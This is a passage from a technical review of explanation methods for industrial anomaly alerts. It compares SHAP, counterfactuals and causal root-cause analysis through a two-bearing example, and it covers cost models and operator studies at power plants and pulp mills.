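The counterfactual in the last row of the table stays below the threshold despite measurement noise because it has a margin. The other three stop as soon as the score drops below the threshold of 4.605, so ordinary noise would push about half of their copies back over it. The last row aims for 2.3, a score that 10% of normal readings exceed. Srinivasan and colleagues cite earlier work that formally requires a margin, so that no reading within a set distance of the counterfactual counts as anomalous. SurvCF(t) also aims past its target.

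A margin makes the change larger, here 1.71 instead of 1.18. It can also rule out bad answers. With B at 3, the score never falls below 4.5 whatever A reads, so software with a target score of 2.3 could not suggest heating bearing A alone.

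## What an explanation can say about the cause of a fault

SHAP values and counterfactuals both start from the readings. To find the root cause (the physical fault whose repair would end the abnormal behaviour), an engineer has to work out what produced those readings. That takes knowledge of the machine, which several methods add as a causal graph or a list of known failures.

### Two faults with the same readings

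In the bearing alert, A reads 0 and B reads 3. Bearing B may be overheating while A runs at its usual temperature, or the whole machine may be hot, perhaps from a heavy load, while sensor A is stuck at its usual value. If bearing A is really at 2.4, the true temperatures would score 4.5, just under the threshold, and sensor A would be the only broken part.

| | Bearing B overheating | Machine hot, sensor A stuck |
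|---|---|---|
| True temperatures (A, B) | 0, 3 | 2.4, 3 |
| Readings (A, B) | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| Interventional SHAP (A, B) | −0.5, 12.0 | −0.5, 12.0 |
| Counterfactual that fits the fault | lower B to 1.82 | raise A to 2.13 |
| Part to repair | bearing B | sensor A |

Each single-sensor counterfactual fits one of the faults. The one that raises A to 2.13 made no sense as a repair, but it is a good clue that sensor A is stuck, because a working sensor would have shown a value close to that. Interventional SHAP attributes the alert to B in both cases, so if sensor A were stuck, an engineer who relied on it would inspect a healthy bearing.

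An explanation method works from the readings, the detector and the background data. All three are the same under both faults, so the explanation is the same too, whatever formula the method uses. If each fault caused half of these alerts, no method could name the right one more than half the time. If maintenance records showed that stuck sensors cause 80% of them, always naming the sensor would be right 80% of the time, but that knowledge would come from the records.

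Other measurements can distinguish the two faults. A stuck sensor's readings often stop fluctuating, which would be visible over an hour, and a technician could check bearing A with a handheld thermometer.

A third possibility is that bearing B is fine and its sensor reads too high. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken, 2026) separates each variable's true value from its recorded value. A real change in the process can spread to whatever the variable affects, while a recording error changes only that variable's reading. If B's temperature affects nothing else that the plant measures, and both kinds of fault produce the same range of values, the two are mathematically indistinguishable.

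Suppose the plant also measures the temperature of the oil leaving bearing B. Hot oil would suggest that the bearing really is hot. If the oil is at its usual temperature, a wrong bearing reading explains both measurements with one failure, whereas a hot bearing would need a second failure to explain the normal oil temperature. Suhr and colleagues' method favors explanations with fewer failures. Without the oil measurement, this preference doesn't help choose between an overheating bearing and a stuck sensor, because each is a single failure.

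### How a working valve took the blame

Sipple and Youssef describe a real failure in which the explanation attributed most of the fault to a part that was working correctly. The equipment was a ventilation unit that warms a room by blowing air past a hot-water coil. A valve regulates the water and a damper regulates the air. The researchers trained a detector on 50 identical units and explained its output with Integrated Gradients.

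| Time | What happened | Where the blame went |
|---|---|---|
| 11:40 | The supply water turned colder, and the controller opened the heating valve further | The valve |
| 11:54 | The valve was 100% open, against an expected 50% | 74% to the valve |
| 12:00 | The room began to cool, and the controller increased the airflow | Partly to the airflow |
| 12:24 | Airflow was 1.2, against an expected 0.5 | 43% and 41%, shared between valve and airflow |

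The attribution may well have been faithful, because the valve's position really was unusual. The machine itself spread the abnormality from one part to another, whereas in smearing the calculation spreads a faulty sensor's error to healthy ones. The controller keeps the room at a steady temperature, so when the water turned cold, it opened the valve further, which kept the temperature up for a while. Once the valve was fully open, the room cooled, and the controller's next response made the airflow look abnormal as well.

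Any control loop can cause an alert to point to a part that isn't faulty. If a fan held bearing B at a fixed temperature and B became worn, B would give off more heat, the fan would speed up, and B's temperature reading would stay normal. The alert would then point to the fan.

Sipple and Youssef conclude that too few independent measurements make a diagnosis ambiguous, and that the cause gets harder to see as a fault develops, so technicians should look at the earliest abnormal readings. Looking at the earliest readings would have helped only partly in this case. At 11:54 there was one main suspected cause instead of two, but it was still the valve, and someone had to ask why a healthy controller would open it.

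### Changing an input and changing a machine

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly affects. If load is what heats both bearings, the graph is:

load → temperature of bearing A → reading A → anomaly score

load → temperature of bearing B → reading B → anomaly score

The "interventions" in interventional SHAP happen in software. Replacing reading A with another number can change only the anomaly score, so it doesn't show how the machine would respond to a physical change. When an operator reduces the load, for example, both temperatures fall, which changes both readings and the score.

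Counterfactuals have the same limitation, which makes them unreliable as instructions. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) proves that when someone makes only the changes in a counterfactual, the result generally matches the counterfactual only if no other variable depends on the ones that changed.

Their main example is a bank that approves a loan if salary plus five times savings reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 falls short. The counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But if the applicant saves 30% of any extra income, a raise to $85,000 also lifts savings to $28,000, which is enough. The $25,000 raise in the first counterfactual is therefore two and a half times as large as necessary.

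In the bearing example, ignoring these effects can make a proposed action fail completely. Suppose heat from B warms A, so that a change of 1 in B changes A by 0.8, in the standardised units used so far. The counterfactual suggests cooling B from 3 to 1.82, but that would also cool A from 0 to −0.94, and the score would be 9.7, still far above the threshold. Cooling B further would never clear the alert, because A would fall with it and remain 2.4 below the value that B's heat should produce. That gap keeps the score at 8 or more.

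If sensor A is stuck instead, its reading stays at 0 whatever the load, so reducing the load until B reads 1.82 ends the alert. The plant then loses output, and a correct alert has ended while the sensor is still broken.

Karimi and colleagues propose searching for the action that takes the least effort instead of the closest set of readings. Their software uses a causal model to predict every reading after each possible action, then checks whether the result would be acceptable. The software should let readings that nobody can set directly, such as a bearing temperature, change when the load does, whereas some counterfactual methods hold them constant. The predicted readings also depend on the type of action, because a thermostat that fixes B's temperature cancels the effect of load, while a fan that removes some heat does not.

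Their method needs a much more detailed model, with an equation for every variable that can be solved for the unmeasured influences on it, given the readings. It also requires that no hidden cause affects several variables. They suggest calling ordinary counterfactuals "contrastive" explanations, because the software that generates them uses no causal knowledge.

### Causal Shapley values

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep the Shapley formula and change the value function to

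v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)].

Here f is the model's output, and "do" means setting the variables in S to their observed values in the real system and letting the variables they affect change in response. The value is the average output that would result. Ordinary interventional SHAP can only attribute direct effects, so if a detector doesn't use load as an input, load receives no attribution even when it heated both bearings. Causal Shapley values can include load's effect through the temperatures, provided that load is one of the variables in the analysis.

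Several graphs can fit the same data. The bearing readings have a correlation of 0.8 whether load heats both bearings, one bearing heats the other, or each heats the other. The attributions for the alert differ, though:

| Reason the temperatures move together | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| Load heats both | −0.5 | 12.0 |
| A heats B | −0.9 | 12.4 |
| B heats A | 3.9 | 7.6 |
| Each heats the other | 3.5 | 8.0 |

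The first row equals interventional SHAP and the last equals conditional SHAP. Each method is therefore correct, in this causal sense, for one kind of machine.

Heskes and colleagues illustrate the difference with bicycle rentals in Washington. On 10 October and 3 December 2012 the temperature was about 13 °C, and their model predicted a little over 6,000 rentals for each day. Interventional SHAP gave almost the same temperature-based explanation for both. Causal Shapley values also attributed part of each prediction to the season, so they could reflect that 13 °C is warm for December and cool for October.

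The method of Heskes and colleagues doesn't need a complete causal graph. A plant could put its variables into ordered groups, such as load and weather first and bearing temperatures second, and state whether the variables within each group share a hidden cause or affect one another. The method then estimates the rest from data, assuming the variables follow a multivariate normal distribution.

A variant called asymmetric Shapley values counts only the orders in which causes come before effects, so as to give root causes more credit. If B heats A, however, it gives 4.0 to B and 7.5 to A, because A's failure to warm up is the larger surprise once B's temperature is known. That split would be useful if sensor A were stuck, but it would mislead an engineer who took "root cause" to mean the bearing that heats the other. Heskes and colleagues also show that adding a causal link of zero strength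 can sharply change the asymmetric values, while the symmetric ones stay the same.

Even when the causal graph is correct, causal Shapley values explain the anomaly score rather than the fault itself. The method predicts downstream effects from relationships learned during normal operation, and a fault may have broken one of those relationships.

### Looking for the broken relationship

Another approach is to look for the variable that stopped responding to its causes in the usual way. Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues (2019), in *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers*, measure how unusual each variable's value is given the values of its direct causes. A very high value can be unremarkable if its causes were also high.

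For the bearings, this requires a record of the load. We assume that load accounts for all of the correlation between A and B, and we measure load in standard deviations, as we do the temperatures. The gaps below are in units of each bearing's normal spread at a given load.

| | Load normal (0) | Load high (3) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected temperature of both bearings | 0 | 2.7 |
| Gap for A, which reads 0 | 0 | −6.0 |
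| Gap for B, which reads 3 | 6.7 | 0.7 |

One extra measurement, the load, separates the two faults. At normal load, B is far too hot. At high load, B is about as hot as it should be, but A's reading is far too low. Engineers still can't tell from the load whether the bearing or its sensor is at fault, for the reason Suhr and colleagues give.

Janzing and colleagues tried the method on daily flows at four measuring stations on English rivers, three of them upstream of the fourth. On 16 March 2019 the downstream flow was 9.58 standard deviations from its average but only 2.39 from the value expected given the upstream flows, so upstream water accounted for most of the flood. In simulations with 190 random graphs, distance from the expected value identified the disturbed variables more reliably than distance from the average. The method was given the correct graph in these simulations, so they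 show how it performs under good conditions.

Budhathoki, Minorics and colleagues (2022), in *Causal structure-based root cause analysis of outliers*, use this idea to explain an abnormal value of one variable. They model each variable as the effect of its causes plus an independent random part, called noise. The software calculates each noise value from the readings. It then replaces some of these values with ones drawn at random from normal operation and calculates how likely an equally extreme result would be. The Shapley formula converts these probabilities into each noise value's share of the anomaly.

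The score for an abnormal value is the negative logarithm of the probability of a value at least as extreme. When bearing B's temperature is B = 3, the score is 5.9. If the load is high, 5.5 of this is attributed to the load and 0.4 to bearing B. If the load is normal, 14.9 is attributed to bearing B and −9.0 to the load, because a bearing this hot is less likely under a normal load.

The method requires a known causal graph without loops and an equation for each variable, and the equations must let the software recover the noise from the readings. It also can't find a cause that isn't one of the listed variables.

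*Root Cause Explanation of Outliers under Noisy Mechanisms* (2023) points out that the method also assumes the fault lies in a variable and the connections between variables are intact. Many faults in plants are in the connections. For example, dirt on a heating coil weakens the effect of water temperature on air temperature, even when the water temperature is normal. The paper extends the method so that it can also attribute a fault to a connection.

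### When the graph is wrong

A wrong arrow in the causal graph can lead the engineer to inspect the wrong part. Suppose the plant has no load data and someone assumes that A heats B. A is exactly average, but B is five normal spreads above the value expected given A, so B is the suspect. If they assume instead that B heats A, B is three standard deviations above average, but A is four normal spreads below the value expected given B, so A is the main suspect. Both graphs fit the normal data equally well, and more data of the same kind would not show which is right.

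If the causal graph leaves out a common cause, everything that cause affects can look faulty. On 13 March 2019, all four river stations had very high scores, even after accounting for the water upstream. Janzing and colleagues think heavy rain was the likely reason, and they had left weather out of the graph. They warn that a high score may simply mean that the assumed graph doesn't hold for that event. In a plant, leaving out outside air temperature or a shared cooling-water supply could cause the same problem.

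Control loops are a more basic problem, because the room temperature affects the valve and the valve affects the room temperature. A graph without loops can represent this only if it treats each moment as a separate set of variables. *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs* (Schkoda, 2025) allows loops and doesn't require the graph in advance, but it assumes linear relationships. Its method produces a shortlist of the true root causes and any of their direct causes on the same loop. In a heating system, the shortlist might contain a valve and the sensor that controls it.

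Even when the graph is correct, the equations still have to be estimated. The calculation for B = 3 depends on how A behaves when B is that hot, but only about one normal reading in 740 has B at 3 or above. *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural Knowledge* (2024) argues that this is a general weakness of methods that fit equations to normal data, because the equations must then be applied in ranges where there was very little data to fit them. The paper reduces the causal knowledge needed by assuming that a single root cause accounts for most of the anomaly.

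### Where a plant could get a causal graph

Maintenance engineers have an advantage over many other users of these methods, because people designed the plant and kept the drawings. Piping diagrams show which way water, steam and oil flow, and control diagrams show which measurement drives which valve. Researchers in other fields already get their graphs from similar sources. Janzing and colleagues took theirs from the layout of the rivers, and Budhathoki and colleagues show how to get one for a website by reversing a chart of which services call which others.

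But drawings leave things out. A piping diagram does not show heat passing through a shared metal frame, and it may not show a bypass fitted years ago. Experienced staff can fill some of these gaps. TU Dresden's *Comparison of projects on industrial fault diagnosis* describes a project running from 2024 to 2027 in which experts draw the causal relations in food processing and packaging lines. The researchers are comparing simple linear diagrams with fuller ones that are more realistic but may overwhelm users. They contrast this with their projects on explainable AI, where the aim is to understand the algorithm instead of the production process.

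Designed tests can settle some of the remaining questions. If engineers warm bearing B slightly at constant load and A warms too, the causal graph should have an arrow from B to A. If A's temperature doesn't change, load or something else they share probably explains the correlation. Changing the load in a few steps, within safe limits, would show how strongly load heats each bearing. These tests take up production time, so they make most sense where two plausible graphs imply different repairs.

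### Diagnosis from a graph of known failures

Engineers can also use what they know about a plant without writing equations. *Combining informed data-driven anomaly detection with knowledge graphs for root cause analysis* (Klein, Malburg and Bergmann, 2025) uses a knowledge graph, which is a database of components, sensors, possible failures and the links between them. Much of its content comes from failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list how each component could fail and what would follow. In one example, the graph links an acceleration sensor to a conveyor motor, strong vibration to a loss of drive power, and that loss of power to a worn bearing.

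Klein and colleagues tested the system on a working model factory with five stations and 61 streams of sensor and control data. They introduced 28 types of failure, including false sensor signals, air leaks and vibrating motors. For each alert, the system worked in three steps:

1. It found the most similar normal window of data and copied its streams into the abnormal window one at a time. Streams whose replacement made the window look more normal became suspects.
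2. It looked up the suspects in the knowledge graph and listed the failures connected to them.
3. It removed failures of components that were inactive at the time, and failures whose expected symptoms were absent.

The first step, a counterfactual search, was not very accurate on its own. Experts considered its highest-ranked stream relevant for only 25% of correctly detected anomalies. With the knowledge graph, the best version found the right failure or component for about 60% of these anomalies, with 4.1 suggested failures or 2.3 suggested components for each correct answer. Random guessing would take about 14 tries among the failures and 7.5 among the 15 components. Checking for activity and symptoms, which requires only a few simple facts about the machine, roughly halved the number of suggestions.

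With a perfect list of suspect streams, the number of components would have fallen from 2.3 to 1.4. Errors in the explanation therefore still increased the number of components, even after the knowledge graph had corrected for many of them.

Klein and colleagues also deleted some of the graph's links, because real graphs are rarely complete. Exact database searches then missed some failures. Methods that represent each item as a list of numbers can predict missing links from similar items, and they sometimes needed only half as many suggestions. When the graph was complete, the exact searches generally did better.

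These results probably overstate how well the method would work in practice. The team built the knowledge graph around the failures in the data set, so it covered all of them, whereas a real plant will have failures that nobody listed. They also diagnosed only correctly detected anomalies. A false alarm would also have produced a list of failures, and a technician would have had to rule them all out.

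In one side experiment, they let the detector learn a graph of the relationships between streams freely from data, then restricted it to the relationships in the knowledge graph. Both versions detected anomalies about equally well, but many of the freely learned relationships had no obvious causal meaning. Good detection is therefore weak evidence that a detector has learned how the machine works.

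There is even less evidence from industry for causal methods in the stricter sense. Schkoda's real data came from biology and cloud computing, and Janzing and colleagues used data from rivers. Klein and colleagues studied something closer to an industrial plant, but it was a single small model factory. Their graph shows possible connections but not the size of any effect.

### The case for a shorter list

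Defenders of non-causal explanations can accept all of this and reply that a technician doesn't need the software to name the cause. A plant may have hundreds of sensors, so a list of three places to look saves time even if the fault is near one of them rather than at it. Sipple and Youssef have the software describe the symptoms and the technician diagnose the fault using knowledge of the equipment.

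Some evidence also comes from real repairs. Technicians recorded which part they had replaced or reconfigured in 53 ventilation units, and in 51 cases the attribution included at least one measurement associated with that part. In the other two cases, technicians repaired the unit long after the first failure.

That 96% is encouraging, but the test was easy to pass. An attribution could include several measurements and passed if at least one was relevant. In the earlier data from the same kind of equipment, each unit reported just 12 measurements, so even a poor method might often have passed. Sipple and Youssef do not report how often random guessing would pass or how long the lists were, so it is hard to say how much searching the attributions saved.

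The valve episode supports the defenders more than it first appears to. The valve was healthy, but it belonged to the heating circuit, so a technician who inspected it and felt a cold supply pipe would have been close to finding the cause. The causal methods also often end with a shortlist, as Schkoda's is designed to.

A short list helps only if it includes the faulty part or something that leads to that part. For the bearing alert, interventional SHAP lists only B, which is worse than no list if sensor A is stuck. The two single-sensor counterfactuals keep both bearings on the list, as do the conditional shares. Checking two bearings with a thermometer takes a few minutes longer than checking one and would find either fault.

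## Choosing and wording an explanation for a maintenance decision

An engineer who receives an alert can dismiss it, check the instrument, inspect a component, repair the component or stop the machine. Attributions and counterfactuals help most in deciding whether to dismiss, check or inspect. Most of the evidence for a repair or shutdown has to come from other sources.

| Decision | What an attribution adds | What a counterfactual adds | Other evidence required |
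|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss the alert | Which readings to look up in the operating log | How far the readings are from a normal score | Load, start-ups, planned work, outcomes of similar alerts |
| Check the instrument | A shortlist of sensors | The value a working sensor might show | Handheld measurement, a second sensor, the raw signal |
| Inspect a component | Where in the plant to start | Which readings disagree | Drawings, access, cost of opening the machine |
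| Repair it | Very little | Very little | Inspection findings, work orders, known failure modes, spare parts |
| Stop the machine | Nothing about danger | Distance from normal, which is not a safety limit | Manufacturer's limits, rate of change, consequences of a failure |

Pashami and colleagues are more pessimistic, arguing that methods that score each input's importance, such as SHAP, meet none of the needs of people making maintenance decisions: trusting the prediction, judging the fault's severity, and planning complicated repairs. That seems too strong, even by their own examples. They suggest that if a truck's alert comes from its engine temperature, the workshop should start with the engine parts or the cooling system, and an attribution can provide that kind of hint. The evidence is limited either way, because the paper describes four industrial cases and doesn't test whether an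 explanation changed anyone's decision.

### Dismissing the alert or checking the instrument

An engineer can reasonably dismiss an alert when something harmless accounts for the readings, such as a start-up or a change of fuel. To judge this, the engineer has to compare the readings with normal operation under the same conditions. Pashami and colleagues show engine temperatures from heavy vehicles in which a misaligned cylinder was easy to detect when compared with a healthy fleet in one set of conditions, with a statistical distance of 0.058 between the temperature distributions. Compared with a healthy fleet in another set of conditions, the distance was only 0.002, and the fault was hard to detect. An engineer could therefore dismiss a real fault because the readings look like those of a healthy machine doing different work.

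Dismissals are also useful data. *From Benchmarks to Production* (2026) describes a system for monitoring electricity production that ranks deviations in a daily report. Experts said this let them concentrate on the most critical ones, and the alerts they confirm or reject gradually become labelled examples. But five operators from the Boxberg power plant in Germany, interviewed by Dix, Koltermann and colleagues for *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, worried that a colleague who rejected everything could train the software to hide true anomalies. Asking for a short reason with each dismissal would make bad labels easier to find.

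If nothing harmless explains the alert, the instrument is usually the easiest thing to check. For the bearing alert, a technician can compare a handheld reading at A with the counterfactual value of 2.13.

The wiring and software between the sensor and the screen can fail too. *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (Klymenko, 2026) calls this data-path corruption. In one example, communication software converted large whole numbers incorrectly, so a working instrument appeared to give a wrong reading. Klymenko's detectors apply statistical tests to one signal at a time to separate process changes, instrument faults and data-path corruption. They identified the right cause in 90% of 260 simulated incidents. They caught all 100 cases of data-path corruption but only 80 of 100 instrument faults. A plant could run tests like these alongside SHAP, which has no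 separate category for a bad signal.

### Inspecting, repairing or stopping

An attribution is most directly useful for choosing what to inspect, since it gives the engineer a list of places to look. Counterfactuals can include too many places. Pashami and colleagues point out that if changing any of several components would restore a normal prediction, the engineer still doesn't know which one to replace. That matters less for the bearing alert, which has only two places to check.

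To choose a repair, engineers need a physical finding and often the machine's history. *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (O'Donncha, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system that combines work orders, meter readings and lists of known failure modes. Practitioners told the researchers that collecting this material for one machine takes 20 to 30 minutes across several systems, while the software takes 15 to 30 seconds. The system rates each machine as "Normal", "Needs Attention" or "Not Enough Data". In a trial on about 1,500 machines and other assets, a substantial portion was rated "Not Enough Data". A SHAP chart has no equivalent rating, because its shares always add up to the full difference in score, however weak the evidence about the fault. The researchers checked whether the system's statements matched its evidence, but not whether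 its recommended repairs were right.

The decision to stop a machine depends on how dangerous the fault is, which the anomaly score doesn't measure. An overheating bearing and a stuck sensor both score 12.5, but only the bearing could wreck the machine. A temperature of B = 1.82 clears the alert, but it isn't necessarily safe. The engineer also needs to know the manufacturer's temperature limit, how fast the temperature is rising, and roughly what else a failure would damage.

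### Choosing what to display

*Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, the guidebook of the European research project EXPLAIN (2022–2025, 15 partners), recommends combining several kinds of explanation for anomaly alerts. It also recommends linking similar past cases to logbook entries, comparing actual trends with normal ones, stating uncertainty and leaving any action to the operator.

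The guidebook's user evidence for this advice comes from the Boxberg interviews, which lasted about 15 minutes each and used a prototype running on exported data. The operators mostly rated the display elements very helpful, but nobody measured whether they found faults faster. According to the guidebook, experienced users were hard to recruit. Its advice is a sensible starting point, but the bearing alert shows that several recommendations need some care.

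Grouping sensors by subsystem shortens the list and removes some false precision. The Boxberg dashboard starts with one area of the plant, such as the coal pulverising system. The interventional and conditional versions of SHAP divide the score differently between the two bearings, but both give them a total of 11.5. They would still agree on that total in a larger plant if the two bearings varied independently of all the other sensors. The screen can show the total for the pair first and the individual sensors on request.

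Plain names help new staff in particular. Power plants label equipment with standard codes such as Q0HFC10, which an experienced operator can read but a young field operator may not recognise. The plain name should appear next to the code, not replace it, because the translation may be wrong. *Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries* reports that its pulp-mill prototype matched some sensor codes with the wrong descriptions, an error discovered too late to fix.

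In a chart of actual and expected readings, "expected" can mean several things. The Boxberg dashboard draws the autoencoder's reconstruction as the normal trend. If the bearing display did the same with PCA, it would show an expected value of 1.5 for both sensors. Predicting each sensor from the other gives 2.4 for A and 0 for B, while the smallest change to B that clears the alert gives 1.82 for B. The chart's label should identify which one it shows. When the engineer is deciding which sensor to check, the values predicted from the other sensor are probably most useful.

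Showing similar past cases fits the way operators already work. Zhang and colleagues interviewed and observed ten operators at two Swedish pulp and paper plants. When the process drifted, the operators compared related readings over up to eight hours. If that wasn't enough, they looked back weeks, months or a year to find a similar situation and see what had worked.

Software can speed up this search. Dix and colleagues treat the reconstruction errors of all the sensors as a fingerprint and group anomalies with similar fingerprints. But the overheating bearing and the stuck sensor have identical fingerprints, so an engineer who relies on the closest past case could choose the wrong repair. It is safer to show the outcomes of all similar cases, with the date, the load and what the technician found.

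Those outcomes are also the best source for stating uncertainty. If technicians found a stuck sensor after three of the last ten similar alerts, the screen should show "three of the last ten" rather than "30%", because the count also shows how little data there is. With ten cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. The anomaly score can't replace this count. Dix and colleagues' automatic summaries call a score "very high" when it is above the 75th percentile, but that label doesn't show how likely any particular fault is.

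### One alert, two messages

Suppose the two bearings belong to a pump, and both normally average 60 °C with a standard deviation of 5 °C. The alert readings are then 60 °C for A and 75 °C for B. A message that wrongly names a cause might read:

> **Bearing B overheating.** Anomaly score 12.5. Main cause: TI-207B. Reduce temperature to 69 °C to restore normal operation.

The numbers are calculated correctly but misused in the message. Sensor TI-207B has the largest share of the score, but that doesn't show that bearing B caused anything. The EXPLAIN Project warns that operators think in terms of causes, while importance scores often reflect correlations. The 69 °C comes from the counterfactual, and a technician can't set it. Similarly, Pashami and colleagues argue that a change that improves a machine's predicted remaining life but not the machine itself is useless at best and probably harmful.

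A message that says only what is known, and what to check first, might read:

> **Bearing temperatures on pump 7 don't match.** At 14:20, sensor A read 60 °C and sensor B read 75 °C. When B reads 75 °C, A normally reads about 72 °C. The cause is not known. Bearing B may be too hot, sensor A may be stuck, or sensor B may be reading high. First, measure both bearings with a handheld thermometer. If only B is hot, inspect bearing B. If both are hot, test sensor A. If neither is hot, test sensor B.

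The thermometer doesn't have to be very accurate, because the technician only has to tell 60 °C from about 72 °C at A and from 75 °C at B. Managers may need a different message. Pashami and colleagues suggest that maintenance engineers need explanations tied to the technical drawings, while managers need the likely costs and savings.

A fixed template could produce this text, but Klymenko tested whether small language models could write more natural explanations without inventing anything. The detectors chose the cause, and the models wrote the explanation. If the text broke any of six rules, the software rejected it and the operator received template text instead. The text had to follow a fixed format, state the chosen cause, assert no other cause, use only numbers found in the evidence, recommend a check that suited the cause and stay within 80 words.

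The models passed in 1,296 of 1,300 cases, and Klymenko rated 46 of a sample of 50 accepted texts as faithful to the evidence. But the smallest model's texts mostly restated what the cause meant, and only 14% quoted a measurement. The rules also can't correct a wrong diagnosis. In the 26 incidents where the detectors chose the wrong cause, every accepted text repeated that cause.

When the models chose the cause themselves, they were right in 47% to 59% of incidents, against 90% for the detectors given the same evidence. Klymenko tested only models small enough to run on one graphics card, so larger ones may do better. For now, the most useful feature to copy is probably the detectors' fourth possible verdict, "undetermined". With that verdict, the rules allow a text to name the causes that the evidence can't separate.

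### When a cheap check comes first

The costs in this example are invented. Opening bearing B costs 4,000 euros, and a handheld temperature check at A costs 50 euros. There is a 30% chance that sensor A is stuck and bearing B is healthy, and the check is always correct.

Opening B immediately wastes 4,000 euros in 30% of cases, or 1,200 euros on average. Checking A first costs 50 euros every time and avoids that waste, so it saves 1,150 euros on average.

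If p is the probability that sensor A is stuck, the check comes first whenever

4,000 × p > 50,

which means whenever p is above 1.25%, or one in 80. Below that, it is cheaper to open B immediately. The engineer doesn't need a precise estimate, because even the low end of the 7% to 65% range is well above this limit.

There is a 70% chance that bearing B really is overheating, and it may get worse while someone fetches a thermometer. The check is no longer worthwhile if, when the bearing is overheating, the delay would add more than about 1,640 euros of damage (1,150 / 0.7).

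### Putting a price on explanations

Hughes, Perinpanayagam and Ball (2025), in *Cost-Efficiency and Cost-Effectiveness of XAI in Predictive Maintenance*, ask when the savings from an explanation make up for a less accurate model. Let f be the cost of a failure and m the cost of the maintenance that prevents it. Acting on a correct alert saves f − m, and acting on a false one wastes m. Predictive maintenance therefore pays for itself if

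m / f < precision,

where precision is the share of alerts that are correct. In the bearing example, 70% of alerts mean that B is overheating, so opening B after every alert pays only if a failure costs more than about 5,710 euros. Hughes and colleagues also give a version in which a false alarm costs only an inspection. With the thermometer check before every opening, a failure would have to cost only about 4,070 euros.

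To compare models, they divide the money a model saves by what a perfect detector without explanations would save. They call the result the cost-effectiveness ratio:

CER = [recall − α × r × (recall + FR)] / (1 − r).

Here r is m / f, recall is the share of real faults the model detects, and FR is the number of false alarms per real fault. The explanatory factor α is the cost of maintenance with an explanation divided by the cost without one, so α = 0.8 means that explanations cut maintenance costs by 20%.

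Suppose a failure of bearing B costs 8,000 euros and the detector never misses one. Of every ten alerts, seven are overheating bearings and three are stuck sensors. Opening B every time gives a ratio of 0.57. If engineers check A first because of the alert message, the average cost per alert falls from 4,000 to 2,850 euros, which makes α 0.71 and raises the ratio to 0.98.

Hughes and colleagues applied the method to published results on engine faults. For one fault, a neural network raised only three false alarms, while a simpler and more transparent model had a precision of 0.647. The transparent model would have to cut maintenance costs by 35.3% to be worth as much as the neural network.

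They also simulated the remaining lifetimes of 300 components to compare a more accurate model without explanations to a less accurate one with them. When maintenance cost half as much as a failure, explanations had to cut maintenance costs by 37% for the two models to be equally valuable. With a 54% cut, the explained model did better than a perfect detector without explanations. But when maintenance cost less than 22% of what a failure cost, no saving on maintenance could offset the cost of the failures that the less accurate model missed.

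These figures show how much an explanation would have to save, but they aren't evidence that any explanation does, because Hughes and colleagues assumed values for α instead of measuring it. A single α also applies equally to all alerts, whereas the temperature check adds 50 euros to the cost of each real bearing fault and saves 3,950 euros on each stuck sensor.

A plant can add SHAP and counterfactuals to its most accurate detector without changing which alerts it raises, so it does not have to trade accuracy for explainability. An explanation saves (1 − α) × m per alert, minus the cost of producing it, where m is the cost of handling an alert without the explanation and α is the fraction of that cost that remains with it. A plant could estimate α by comparing what engineers spend on similar alerts with and without the explanation. If engineers already check what the explanation points to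 every time, α is 1 and the explanation saves nothing.

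## What studies with operators and engineers found

Hughes and colleagues had to assume how much an explanation saves. To measure it, researchers would have to give engineers some alerts with an explanation and some without, and check whether the diagnoses improve. In studies at a power plant, a copper mine and pulp mills, researchers instead asked operators what they thought of a prototype. The operators mostly liked it, but the researchers didn't score any diagnoses. Researchers did score performance in controlled experiments with students and online participants, and found little or no benefit.

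### Five operators at Boxberg

Dix and colleagues showed their anomaly dashboard to five Boxberg operators in September 2023, during a training day at the power company's simulator centre. The operators' experience ranged from a few months to about 40 years. Some worked in the control room, and others were field operators, who inspect and repair equipment. After a presentation to the whole group, each operator gave an interview of about 15 minutes and rated every part of the dashboard from 0 ("not helpful at all") to 4 ("absolutely helpful").

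The chart of each sensor's contribution to the anomaly got the highest ratings. Operators said it would help them decide where to send a field operator. Most also rated the comparison of actual and expected trends "absolutely helpful". Their current screens don't show what is normal for a sensor, so they have to look up its limits deep in the control system and compare them with the trend by hand. They also liked the list of alarms that had sounded during the anomaly, which they said would save them a search. The researchers had doubted its value because the control system already shows every alarm.

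Most of these reasons are about saving effort and would apply to almost any screen that put the same information in one place, so the ratings are weak evidence about SHAP or counterfactuals. The expected trend was the autoencoder's reconstruction, and the contribution chart showed each sensor's share of the reconstruction error. This error can be wrongly attributed to healthy sensors, and an operator who sees the chart for a few minutes cannot tell whether the shares are right.

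Dix and colleagues wanted the dashboard to help operators judge whether an alert is real, but the interviews didn't test this. No operator had to separate real anomalies from false ones, name a cause, or do the same task with the existing screens. The operators also gave their opinions to the team that had built the dashboard, and two members of that team worked for the operators' employer. This may have made the ratings more favorable.

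The interviews are better evidence about how operators want to work. All five interviewees agreed that the software should only raise alerts and never act on the plant. Operators wanted the dashboard on a separate screen or available on demand, because their screens are already full. A field operator pointed out that only someone standing next to the machine can notice some problems, such as an engine that sounds wrong.

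### Importance scores and past cases at a pulp mill

In February 2024, Zhang and colleagues had five operators from a Swedish pulp manufacturer each try two kinds of explanation. The operators used a prototype that forecast the Kappa value, a measure of how much lignin remains in the pulp. The ideal value is 30, and the prototype treated 27 to 32 as acceptable. One panel ranked the sensors by their importance to the forecast. Another showed five similar past periods in which Kappa had stayed in the acceptable range. The researchers called these periods counterfactuals.

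Both explanations differ from those an anomaly alert would come with. The importance scores came from inside the forecasting model rather than from SHAP. The counterfactuals were whole past periods chosen for their similarity, rather than the smallest change that would alter the result. The prototype forecast product quality and didn't raise alerts.

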